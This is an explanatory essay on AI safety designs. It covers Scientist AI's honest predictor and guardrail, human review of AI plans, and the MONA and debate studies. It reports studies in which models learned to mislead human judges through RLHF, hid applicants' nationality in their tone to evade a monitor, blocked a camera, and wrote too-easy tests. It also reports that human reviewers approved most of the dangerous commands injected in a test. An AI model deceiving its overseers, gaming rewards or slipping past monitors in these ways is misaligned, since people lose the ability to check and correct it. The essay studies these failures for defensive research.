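Here Dₙ is the fixed set of n training records, y is the statement in question, and x is its context. P₀ is the prior probability distribution over possible causal accounts of the world. It could, for example, give more weight to accounts with shorter descriptions.

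Suppose the prior probability that late registration shortens the total wait is 50%. The data contain a manager's claim that it does, but the hospital bases managers' pay on the wait after registration, so this manager would be just as likely to make the claim if it were false. The claim therefore leaves the probability at 50%. If a nurse's count of arrivals is four times as likely when late registration doesn't help as when it does, the probability falls to 1 / (1 + 4) = 20%. A system that imitated managers would assign a high probability to late registration helping.

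No computer can calculate this posterior exactly for a large body of text, so training minimises a loss that is zero only when all the Predictor's answers match it. For harder questions, a second model called the Explainer proposes intermediate statements, and the Predictor assigns their probabilities. Asked whether Plan B lengthens the total wait, the Explainer might propose "a queue forms outside". If the Predictor gives that 90%, and thinks the wait lengthens with probability 95% if a queue forms and 10% if not, the answer is

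0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 86.5%.

Fornasiere and colleagues call the two parts the estimator and the generator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, because it can reject a misleading argument from the generator.

Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the kind of model and the data, and not on the effects of those answers. An honest Predictor can still be wrong. They also think that phrasing questions as facts partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, because the Predictor then estimates whether patients will wait 85 minutes rather than whether a person would say so. They concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, and that these beliefs would never appear in the Explainer's statements.

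### Removing the reward for influence

Consequence-invariant training is meant to stop the Predictor from acquiring goals of its own, whereas contextualisation is meant to stop it from copying people's goals. Training may not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, which is developing the system, compares the danger to a Brazilian footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

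The rule excludes reinforcement learning from real-world results, and it also restricts ordinary engineering. A developer might train five predictors, let hospitals use each for a year, and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. The winner could be the one whose 95% forecast emptied the maternity department. Bengio and colleagues forbid this and require developers to choose between versions by how well each fits the fixed data. Outcomes after deployment can still enter the data for a later training run as ordinary records.

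The Predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and it must do so to be useful. During training, it answers questions such as "If the published chance were 30%, how likely would closure be?" For the maternity department, it should answer 20% for any published chance below 50% and 95% for any chance of 50% or more, and it gets no reward for either answer coming true.

The formal definition uses symmetries, which are rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such symmetry, rearranging the predictors in the same way leaves each training step exactly as likely as before. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which a number moves up or down by one at random, and the published forecast influences the direction. If up and down are interchangeable under the prior, a consequence-invariant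 predictor that steers the number towards +5 must steer it just as strongly towards −5.

This protection has gaps, which they point out. It allows steering towards zero, because swapping up and down leaves zero where it is. More generally, the definition restrains the predictor only where the prior treats different futures alike, and the prior does not treat a hospital staying open and a hospital closing alike. Protection in such cases comes mainly from the plain-language rule about what training may reward.

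### Choosing what to release

A scaffold around the Predictor decides what users see. For a forecast that may affect its subject, it looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(closure | the hospital publishes q),

where Q is the Predictor's answer. In the maternity case both 0.20 and 0.95 qualify, and the scaffold can pick 0.20 by a written rule that prefers the forecast with the lower risk of harm. An accuracy reward would have made the same choice silently, and the other way. If no number qualifies, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest.

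The scaffold also acts as a guardrail. It uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer, rather than staying silent, would raise the risk of a harm H that the designers have specified. It measures risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. Suppose H is the closure of the department, which has a 20% chance if the hospital publishes nothing. Publishing a forecast of 20% leaves that chance unchanged, but publishing a forecast of 95% raises it to 95%. The log-odds then rise from −1.39 to 2.94, an increase of 4.33, so with a threshold of 1 the scaffold would withhold the 95% forecast.

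This comparison treats silence as the safe choice, but in an emergency department, withholding a warning can also hurt patients. Bengio and colleagues say that such settings need a separate analysis. The guardrail's forecasts of harm also have to be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues say that accurately evaluating what would happen if the system gave a different answer is an open problem.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

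Training never reaches the exact posterior, so some imperfect predictor will be deployed. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that it is dangerous. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H, compared with never answering at all, by more than a limit that the designers set. The bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

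The two factors, R_shell and C_bad, depend on sorting all possible predictors into bands with nearly equal loss, so that the predictors in each band are about equally far from the posterior. A new network's random parameters make some predictors more likely than others before training. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under those starting probabilities. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band.

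The proof starts within a single band, where the dangerous share is at most R_shell before training and so at most C_bad times R_shell afterward. The overall chance is an average across bands, so it is also at most C_bad times R_shell. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million. If C_bad is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

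Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem follows from its conditions by algebra alone, and that nobody can directly compute either factor in practice. The case for safety therefore depends on the reasons for thinking that both factors are small.

### Why the two factors might be small

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many mistakes that fit together. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 critical messages each. The Predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all of them is

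0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

This is only an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the assumption makes a large difference. A network that has learned to underrate one kind of slow psychological harm would make the same mistake in every conversation. If 1% of predictors have that flaw, 1% are dangerous, however many messages the flaw affects.

An appendix to the paper allows for this problem. It bounds the dangerous share in a band by

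e^(K + M + ln N − dΨ),

where K measures how far training happens to favour dangerous predictors, M how far the random start favours them, and N the number of error patterns that would cause the harm. The last term measures how rare each pattern is, with d roughly equal to the number of questions the Predictor could answer. The bound is tiny if that term far exceeds the others. But it can shrink drastically if harmful errors lie in directions where a network can vary widely with little effect on its loss, and a shared flaw might be exactly that.

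C_bad should be small because a consequence-invariant training signal contains no information about which predictors are dangerous. Training can therefore favour dangerous predictors only by accident, if they happen to share some feature that the signal rewards. This is a good reason to expect C_bad to be much smaller than under training that rewards a chatbot for keeping people talking, but it isn't enough to calculate a value for C_bad.

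Developers could show that a claimed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous predictors in one band. Showing that R_shell is small is harder, because the bands that matter contain predictors nearly as good as a trained one. Random parameters almost never produce such predictors, so simple sampling would not find any to count.

The prior and the data must also not have been chosen to steer the outcome. The exact posterior must itself be safe over a whole period of use with the guardrail in place, and checking answers one at a time does not ensure this. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and each of 100 answers adds 0.05 to the log-odds of harm. The guardrail releases all of them, and if their effects add up, a risk of 0.1% becomes about 13%.

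The same paper has a simpler result that does not depend on the argument about C_bad. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as the posterior would be. This result does not apply to a predictor whose training stops early, which is the case the main theorem was meant to cover.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers only danger from hidden goals or coordinated errors inside the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude errors caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, and agents built on top of the Predictor. They leave adversarial questions and groups of interacting Predictors to future work. Because the theorem measures harm using the posterior's probabilities, it gives no protection against dangers that are not evident from the data.

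The exclusion of honest mistakes matters a great deal for an advisory planner. The Predictor could serve as `prediction_function` in Karnofsky's program, the part that worried Tallinn. But the planner's search would favour any rota whose wait the Predictor badly underestimates, just as it favours a bad plan that a judge model overrates. This would happen even if the mistakes were not coordinated inside the Predictor, because the search selects for them.

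The exclusion of agents also applies to any scaffold that queries the Predictor about what to do and then acts on the answer. Bengio and colleagues hope to develop safety arguments for such systems later. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the Predictor a supporting role in these systems. For example, an agent might propose installing a software patch, and the Predictor would forecast the consequences. Independent checks and operational controls would provide the other safeguards.

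### What exists so far

The July 2026 paper lists requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm. Someone still has to build a program that can process an internet's worth of text and reliably separate measurements from claims. The paper suggests a loss function that might satisfy the informal rule about consequences by stopping errors about the future from changing the Predictor's explanations of the past. It does not show that this loss function meets the formal definition, and the relationship between the rule and the definition is still being studied.

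Developers would also have to train the Predictor from scratch on converted data, because an existing language model may already have absorbed human goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor could in principle retain everything a language model learns from the same text, but they have not tested this. They suggest fine-tuning an existing model as an experiment, which could give some evidence about the method but not the same assurance as training from scratch.

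None of the three papers listed on LawZero's research page tests Scientist AI. Only one reports experiments, which test whether language models can detect noise added to their internal activations. The page omits the July 2026 paper, so other results may exist. Fornasiere and colleagues say they are evaluating each component at increasing scales. For now, the case for Scientist AI is theoretical, and there is no published measurement of how much accuracy the design gains or loses.

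### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor cannot improve its score by changing the world, because its training data are fixed. This is their reply to a common worry that accuracy is itself a goal, and that a capable enough system would protect itself or gather resources to become more accurate. The reply addresses what training rewards, but it is less conclusive about an inner optimiser, a goal-seeking process that training might accidentally produce inside the network. They argue that such a process would need a long series of coordinated errors to do serious harm, which brings the argument back to R_shell and C_bad.

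*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the system cannot learn what causes what without acting. For example, hospitals with more triage doctors may have longer waits only because busy hospitals hire more of them, and however many such records the system has, more than one causal explanation will fit them. A commenter replied that causes usually come before effects and that an AI can learn from the causal language people use. The essay's author answered that such a system would only index human knowledge and would not be a scientist.

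The objection is right about passive observations, but the training data would also include the results of experiments that people have run. The Predictor could learn about causes from a randomised trial of triage doctors, though it could not run a new trial itself. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold search databases and run simulations, as long as the results enter as context for a question and do not train the Predictor to influence the world. People could run the experiments that such a system recommends, but the essay is probably right, for the reasons Gwern gives, that laboratories which let an AI run its own experiments would stay ahead.

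In another of the essay's examples, someone asks how to cure cancer and gets a series of steps that includes building an AI agent to do it. The Predictor alone could not give that answer, because it only returns probabilities. But a scaffold could generate candidate plans and ask the Predictor how likely each is to work, and the Predictor might correctly rate "build a powerful agent" highest. The guardrail should withhold that answer if it predicts that releasing it would lead to harm. If the designers left this kind of harm out of H, or the Predictor underestimates its probability, the user receives the plan with an accurate estimate of its chance of curing cancer and has to decide whether to build the agent.

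## Leaving the decision to a person

An advisory planner's last safeguard is that nothing happens until a person agrees to it. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky said he had thought a good deal about what and how much people gain when a human "approves a suggestion" made by an AI, but had not made much progress in stating it precisely. Part of the answer can be calculated if someone can measure how well the human reviews plans.

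### How much a reviewer filters out

Suppose the hospital's planner submits 100 plans, and 10 of them improve the measured wait without helping patients. The manager catches 80% of these bad plans and mistakenly rejects 10% of the good ones. The manager therefore approves 2 bad plans and 81 good ones, so 2.4% of the approved plans are bad. Without a review, 10% would be.

Now suppose the planner has learned which cheats managers tend to miss, and the catch rate falls to 20%. The manager approves 8 cheats and 81 good plans, so 9% of the approved plans are cheats. The manager still rejects as many good plans as before, but the review has lost almost all of its benefit.

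In general, let b be the share of submitted plans that cheat, c the share of cheats that the reviewer catches, and r the share of good plans that the reviewer rejects. The odds that an approved plan cheats are

b / (1 − b) × (1 − c) / (1 − r).

A review helps only if c is larger than r. A manager who rejects one plan in ten at random does not change the odds, even if the procedure looks strict.

The result also depends on b, which the planner's search determines. If the planner keeps the best of 1,000 drafts under a flawed objective, nearly every plan it submits may be a cheat. If all of 100 submitted plans are cheats, a manager who catches 80% of them still approves 20 bad plans and no good ones.

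The formula leaves out what happens after a rejection. If a manager turns down Plan B and explains that patients would queue outside, the developers have a reason to fix the objective, and fixing it lowers b the next time. Karnofsky's case for tools relied on this kind of correction. Such correction works only when the manager notices the problem, so it also depends on c.

### What the reviewer can check

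The catch rate depends on what the reviewer can compare a plan with. A driver can look at a route and see that it ends in the wrong town. A manager can check Plan B almost as easily, by adding the 65 minutes at the door to the 20 minutes after registration. In such cases, checking a plan is far easier than finding one, so a person can usefully review plans from a planner that is much better than they are at finding them.

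To check a proposal like the cancer protein, a laboratory has to make the protein and test it, because reading the proposal isn't enough. The reviewer first decides whether the experiment is safe to run, and later whether its results justify going further. Both decisions are easier than judging the original claim, unless the experiment itself is dangerous.

Some plans, such as merging two hospitals or changing a country's tax system, cannot be properly tested without carrying them out. The reviewer can look at similar past cases, but otherwise has only the planner's argument. The share of bad plans that reviewers catch then depends on how well they can tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

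### Persuasion by AI systems

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how persuasive AI systems and skilled humans are. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which policy stances to argue for, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

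The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who had by then practised against it. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

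In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Unlike a hospital manager, these participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, and the AI was instructed to persuade them. The manager also knows the subject, but this may not help much, since the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. The effect faded, which is somewhat reassuring if the manager can take a long time to decide, but the experiments did not measure what remains after a week.

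The result about volume suggests limiting the length of the planner's report so that the manager can check each claim. But with a limit, the planner could leave out the queue at the door, and the omission would seem justified by the lack of space.

### Models trained on people's approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings, could teach a hospital's planner to persuade the manager, even though nobody would instruct it to. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers harder to catch.

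The researchers hired 35 people to judge answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. After RLHF, people approved the models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the set-up, but the answers were barely more accurate. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 59% to 35%, much like the manager's catch rate in the arithmetic above. Some of the faulty programs passed every test that the students wrote for them.

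These numbers may be unreliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories off early. In 86–88% of cases, the model had too little of the story to work out the answer, and the reward model had none of it. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with a newer model and the full stories, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. They did not rerun the tests with human judges, and they still accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

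The criticism undermines the claim that standard training produces misleading models. But the faulty set-up resembles having a planner whose plans people can test only by carrying them out. Without the story, the model could not find the right answer and its judge could not recognise it, so training could reward only how good an argument sounded. When both had the story, correct answers earned more reward.

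*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment with a related result. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, and on a test about shopping advice it increased four kinds of misleading language. One was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The short report on Plan B, which gives the wait after registration and omits the door, would be an example.

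### How carefully people review an AI's proposals

Reviewers can also miss bad plans when nobody is trying to fool them. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments in which people and AI systems worked together on a task. On average, the pair did worse than the better of the two working alone. Pairs tended to do better than either alone when the person was better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

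Karnofsky's planner is meant to be better than experts at nearly everything, so on this evidence a human reviewer would lower the average quality of its decisions. A hospital might accept that in exchange for protection against a rare disastrous plan. How much protection it gets depends on how often reviewers catch such plans.

Users of Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, approve 97% of its requests to carry out a step, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates are discouraging for human approval as a safeguard, but most of the requests are probably harmless, so the rates do not show how many harmful ones users approve.

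To find that out, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced the text of one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

If the hospital's manager caught 13.6% of cheats and rejected 3% of good plans, 9% of the approved plans would be cheats, the same share as with the planner that had learned its reviewer's weaknesses. Here the reviewers missed cheats because they had clicked through too many requests, not because anyone had studied them.

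Anthropic had a reason to publish this, since it was replacing the requests with the classifier as the default for many customers. The testers were also in a test environment, where a mistake would not harm them, and people may be more careful with their own files. But many users had already stopped reviewing the requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

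Users treat whole plans differently from step-by-step permission requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. Some of those users must simply have wanted something else, so the figure does not show that people catch dangerous plans, but it suggests that they read them. This favours the advisory planner, which presents whole plans, over an agent that asks for permission at every step. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

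A hospital should therefore reserve its manager's attention for a few large decisions. *The Oversight Game* (2025) separates when to apply oversight from how to apply it, and proves that under certain structural conditions an AI can aim to minimise oversight and remain safe. Someone still has to establish that a given hospital meets those conditions.

### Approval as a training signal

People can also use their approval to train the planner before it proposes anything. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a way to do this that is meant to avoid some of the problems with RLHF. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

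Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to choose each step so as to maximise the total

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

where r₁ is the reward for the present step, the later terms are rewards for later steps, and γ is a discount factor. The model can therefore learn to take a step now because it makes a high reward possible later. With MONA, training maximises only

r₁ + A₁,

where A₁ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the present step will be in future. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

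For example, suppose the hospital's planner makes one proposal in March and another in April. In March it can suggest that nurses either keep counting arrivals at the door or stop. If they stop, the planner can propose Plan B in April and nobody will have a record of the queue outside. With invented scores, and no discount for the later one, the choice looks like this:

| March proposal | Score in March, including approval | Score in April | Total |
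|---|---|---|---|
| Stop counting arrivals | −1 | 10 | 9 |
| Keep counting arrivals | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours the proposal to stop counting because it has the higher total. MONA favours keeping the count because it compares only the March scores. The manager needed only to see no good reason to stop counting, not to recognise the trick.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three artificial settings, each with a way to cheat that takes more than one step. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model, and the third used a simple simulated grid.

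| Task | The trick | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write tests for a program, then the program | Write tests that are correct but too easy | High score on its own tests, poor programs | Lower score on its own tests, better programs |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on it | Hide the nationality in the wording | Decisions depended on nationality | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
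| Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Block the camera, then push in both boxes | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while a positive cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary model learned to describe the same finances in a more doubtful tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and the monitor didn't detect this. Under MONA, the model scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

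The method needs both a short-sighted model and an approver. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) explains that a short-sighted model can still stumble on a trick that earns immediate reward, while a far-sighted model can influence its approver over many steps.

The approval also has to be independent of results. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task. The trick returned, because the model being trained learned to signal nationality to the copy through its tone. This limits how a hospital could use trials. A week's test of a staffing plan is a good basis for deciding on the plan, but including the result in the planner's reward would again reward the planner for whatever makes the test look good.

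MONA reduces performance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, which experts thought was a blunder until it turned out to be brilliant. A model trained with MONA would probably not learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved it. Judging a step is easier than inventing it, so the method could still produce a planner that is better than its overseers, though perhaps not one that finds good steps that they can't recognise as good. The researchers do not recommend MONA for today's systems, because they consider the risks too small to justify the loss in performance.

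The more serious limit for an advisory planner is that MONA does not prevent tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the overseer or getting one misleading report approved. The researchers advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, but a complete plan for merging two hospitals is much larger than that.

### Debate between AI systems

A second AI could help the manager evaluate a large plan by arguing against it. In the debate method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable systems defend opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. If one system argues for Plan B, the other has an incentive to point out the queue at the door.

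Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technical subject, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the subject. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words.

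Debate raised the participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. An ordinary advisory planner is more similar to this single adviser than to a debate. A weighted vote among several people who had read the debate did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

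After a debate, individual judges did only slightly better than the 50% they would have got by guessing. If the hospital's manager were right 57.6% of the time about both good plans and cheats, the manager would reject 38 of the 90 good plans and approve 4 of the 10 cheats, so about 7.6% of the approved plans would be cheats. But the judges were answering hard questions with no background in the subject, and a manager should do better with staffing plans.

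Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges in 121 of 196 trials (62%) sided with the debater who used a biased argument. The kind of reasoning the judges said they relied on made no difference to the result.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. The critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points.

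In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge only summarised what the critic had said. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. They also found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so a hospital could get most of the benefit by attaching a single page of objections to each plan.

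The two systems can also work through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing as opponents, as they did in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026). The weakest judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. The experiment covered one pair of models, and it suggests that the best format depends on how much of an argument the judge can follow.

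Debate can also serve as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the first model responded before an AI judge gave its verdict. Carro and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that debate training makes models exploit their reward less than standard training with AI feedback. They also mention another 2026 experiment in which debaters learned to exploit the judge while also improving at mathematics.

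Critics help most when the manager can check what they say. If a critic objects that Plan B will leave patients waiting outside, the manager can ask for the figures or send someone to count. But if the planner proposes a merger and the critic predicts that experienced nurses will leave within three years, the manager has to weigh the two arguments without being able to test either before signing.

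## Judging whether alignment work is still needed

Karnofsky concluded that an advisory planner could make the Singularity Institute's research on safe goals unnecessary, but Yudkowsky thought that building the planner safely would require most of that research. They debated this in the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, where Karnofsky proposed a way to develop a planner without settling the theory first.

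### Karnofsky's test-and-adjust procedure

Karnofsky expected advanced software to help people make such software safe. In his 2011 exchange with Tallinn, he predicted that people working with computers would outdo unaided people in every field before computers did so alone. Because this included the study of intelligence, researchers would have better methods for designing an AGI before anyone built one, and the institute's earlier work would be moot. By 2012 he expected the planner itself to help in this way. It would show its reasoning, and people could use it to test any utility function before putting it into an agent.

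In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he set out a procedure:

1. Write a program that computes the best policy for some objective, prints it with a fixed routine and answers questions about its effects. The program has no code for carrying the policy out.
2. Run the program and question it. If the policy looks destructive, change the program, for instance its objective, and repeat until the policy looks safe and desirable.
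3. Carry out the policy by other means.
4. Go through the second and third steps again until the program reliably produces good policies, and then consider automating more.

In the hospital, the program might first print Plan B, which registers patients later. The manager asks how long patients will stand at the door and gets the answer "65 minutes". Without needing a theory of human values, a programmer changes the objective to count the wait from arrival, and the next run prints Plan A. One commenter suggested that if such a program's data included all of Wikipedia, people could also question it by reading the future versions of Wikipedia that it predicted under a given policy.

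Karnofsky considered this procedure better than working out a theory of Friendliness first, because it relies on experiment. Its weak point is that the programmers stop when a policy looks safe. Suppose one in ten of the objectives they try is right, and the resulting policy looks safe 90% of the time when the objective is right and 20% of the time when it is wrong. Out of every 100 objectives, they would accept 9 right ones and 18 wrong ones, so the procedure would end with a wrong objective two times in three, however many rounds it takes. If their questions exposed 99% of the bad policies instead of 80%, it would end with a wrong one only 9% of the time.

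The programmers should also learn from each policy they reject, which raises the share of right objectives in later rounds. But a change can introduce a fault that early rounds do not reveal. The commenters discussed giving a chess program a rule to rescue its light-squared bishop whenever it is in danger. The rest of the program would still search as if opponents had no special interest in that bishop. The program might do well for many games, then lose badly to a strong player who had noticed the rule and kept threatening the bishop.

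Another commenter thought the danger was limited because a planner whose policies people could understand would not be clever enough to be dangerous. But even simple policies can do great harm. The argument is stronger if people refuse every policy they do not understand, though they may think they understand a policy when they do not.

### The overlap of skills

Yudkowsky compared Karnofsky's view to supposing that someone who optimises sales for an orange company could not do it for a banana company. An agent and an advisory planner both need a model of the world and a way to find the user inside that model. He expected the two designs to look much more alike on the inside than on the outside. To build the planner, he would assemble "mostly—though not quite exactly" the same team.

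The skill he had in mind is reading the equations of a design and working out what it would do in the real world. His example was AIXI, whose equation implies that it would seize control of its reward. An advisory planner also raises questions that only this kind of analysis can answer. These include how much risk disappears when the system cannot modify itself, how much disappears when people carry out the plans, how much safety their approval adds, and whether it is feasible to build the planner.

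The claim that the planner would make earlier theory moot faces a further difficulty, which *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* raises about a "philosophical AI". People could ask such a system which AI to build, but they would have to recognise a correct answer. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know which moves it would choose, but they understood exactly what kind of calculation produced them. Yudkowsky saw no comparable way for programmers to write a program that they knew would solve a deep philosophical puzzle whose answer they did not know.

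This objection applies to only some advice about AI safety. If the planner proposes an experiment or a mathematical proof, researchers can often check it even if they couldn't have come up with it themselves. Karnofsky's prediction is plausible for that part of the work. But to judge advice about which values an AI should have, or whether a definition of safety leaves something out, researchers would need much of the understanding that the planner was supposed to replace.

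The overlap argument has held up well. Researchers who took advisory systems seriously went on to study quantilizers, counterfactual oracles and ways of eliciting latent knowledge, all of which is alignment work. But the argument covers only which problems developers have to work on, not how completely they have to solve them. Because people can reject a planner's proposals, its developer can tolerate more mistakes than an agent's developer can, provided that people notice them.

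The argument also does not show that the institute's kind of theory was the right preparation. Much of what researchers now know about judge models, honest reports and training on approval comes from experiments on working systems, as Karnofsky would have wanted.

### Software that people cannot develop by trial and error

Karnofsky asked why programmers couldn't develop AI as they had developed so much other useful software, by running it, looking at the results and improving it. Yudkowsky answered that AI does not come from extending ordinary programs. He argued that a programmer who starts with a route planner and keeps adding kinds of plan will not reach general intelligence, because the programmer is still solving each problem instead of writing software that can work out how to solve problems.

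Yudkowsky also distrusted the analogy itself. The economist Robin Hanson compared the arrival of AI to the farming and industrial revolutions, the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it to the steady improvement of computer chips, and each analogy suggested a different future. Yudkowsky wanted to discuss what a particular design would do instead of which earlier technology it resembled. That is reasonable, but it does not answer Karnofsky's question, because developers could still learn from running AI even if it is a different kind of software.

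Karnofsky then asked for examples of existing software where trial and error had not worked and people had needed to establish safety beforehand. A commenter offered two, cryptographic libraries and the space shuttle's navigation software. At the time, security experts were criticising CryptoCat, a chat program that had not warned users clearly enough that cryptographers had not vetted it. Cryptography suits the argument because users cannot see the failure, since a weakly encrypted message looks just as scrambled as a strongly encrypted one. Similarly, a manager who reads a misleading report on a staffing plan may see no sign that anything is wrong.

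The next commenter pointed out that cryptographic schemes also fail after a hundred researchers have checked the proof. The proof may assume exact numbers where the computer rounds them, or a reliable source of randomness that the hardware lacks. It may also ignore that an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from how long a calculation takes, or from the heat and radio waves the processor gives off.

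Karnofsky had already used cryptography to support his own side. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that researchers would show an AI design to be safe and then discover an error in the proof or in its definition of safety. Dai noted that such mistakes still happened in cryptography after decades of work on the methods. The example is therefore evidence against relying on either man's preferred method alone. The shuttle's software had also been debugged in practice for years, as another commenter observed, and its programmers could run it in simulation first.

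### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) withdrew much of his earlier scepticism. In 2012 he had wondered why so few AI experts worried about the problem the institute was working on. He had guessed that they had strong reasons they had not bothered to explain, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them.

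According to his longer personal account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. Many had no interest in the alignment problem, but they did not seem to him to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. When Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, he expected researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it received a lot of positive attention, and he saw no researcher respond with an argument like his own about tools. By early 2015 he considered the alignment problem a real risk.

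He also changed his mind about the technology. Reinforcement learning made it look much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. He had assumed that programmers could usually make it possible to see how a program reached its answer, but neural networks made this very hard. He still thought the tool approach had some potential, but he now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

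These reasons mostly concern whether anyone can build a transparent planner and do not settle whether it would be safe, so his revision only partly concedes to Yudkowsky. The loss of transparency is the more damaging part, because the second step of his procedure requires that people can question the program and trust what they learn. He had also become less pessimistic about ideas that nobody could test through repeated trial and feedback, though he still valued that feedback highly.

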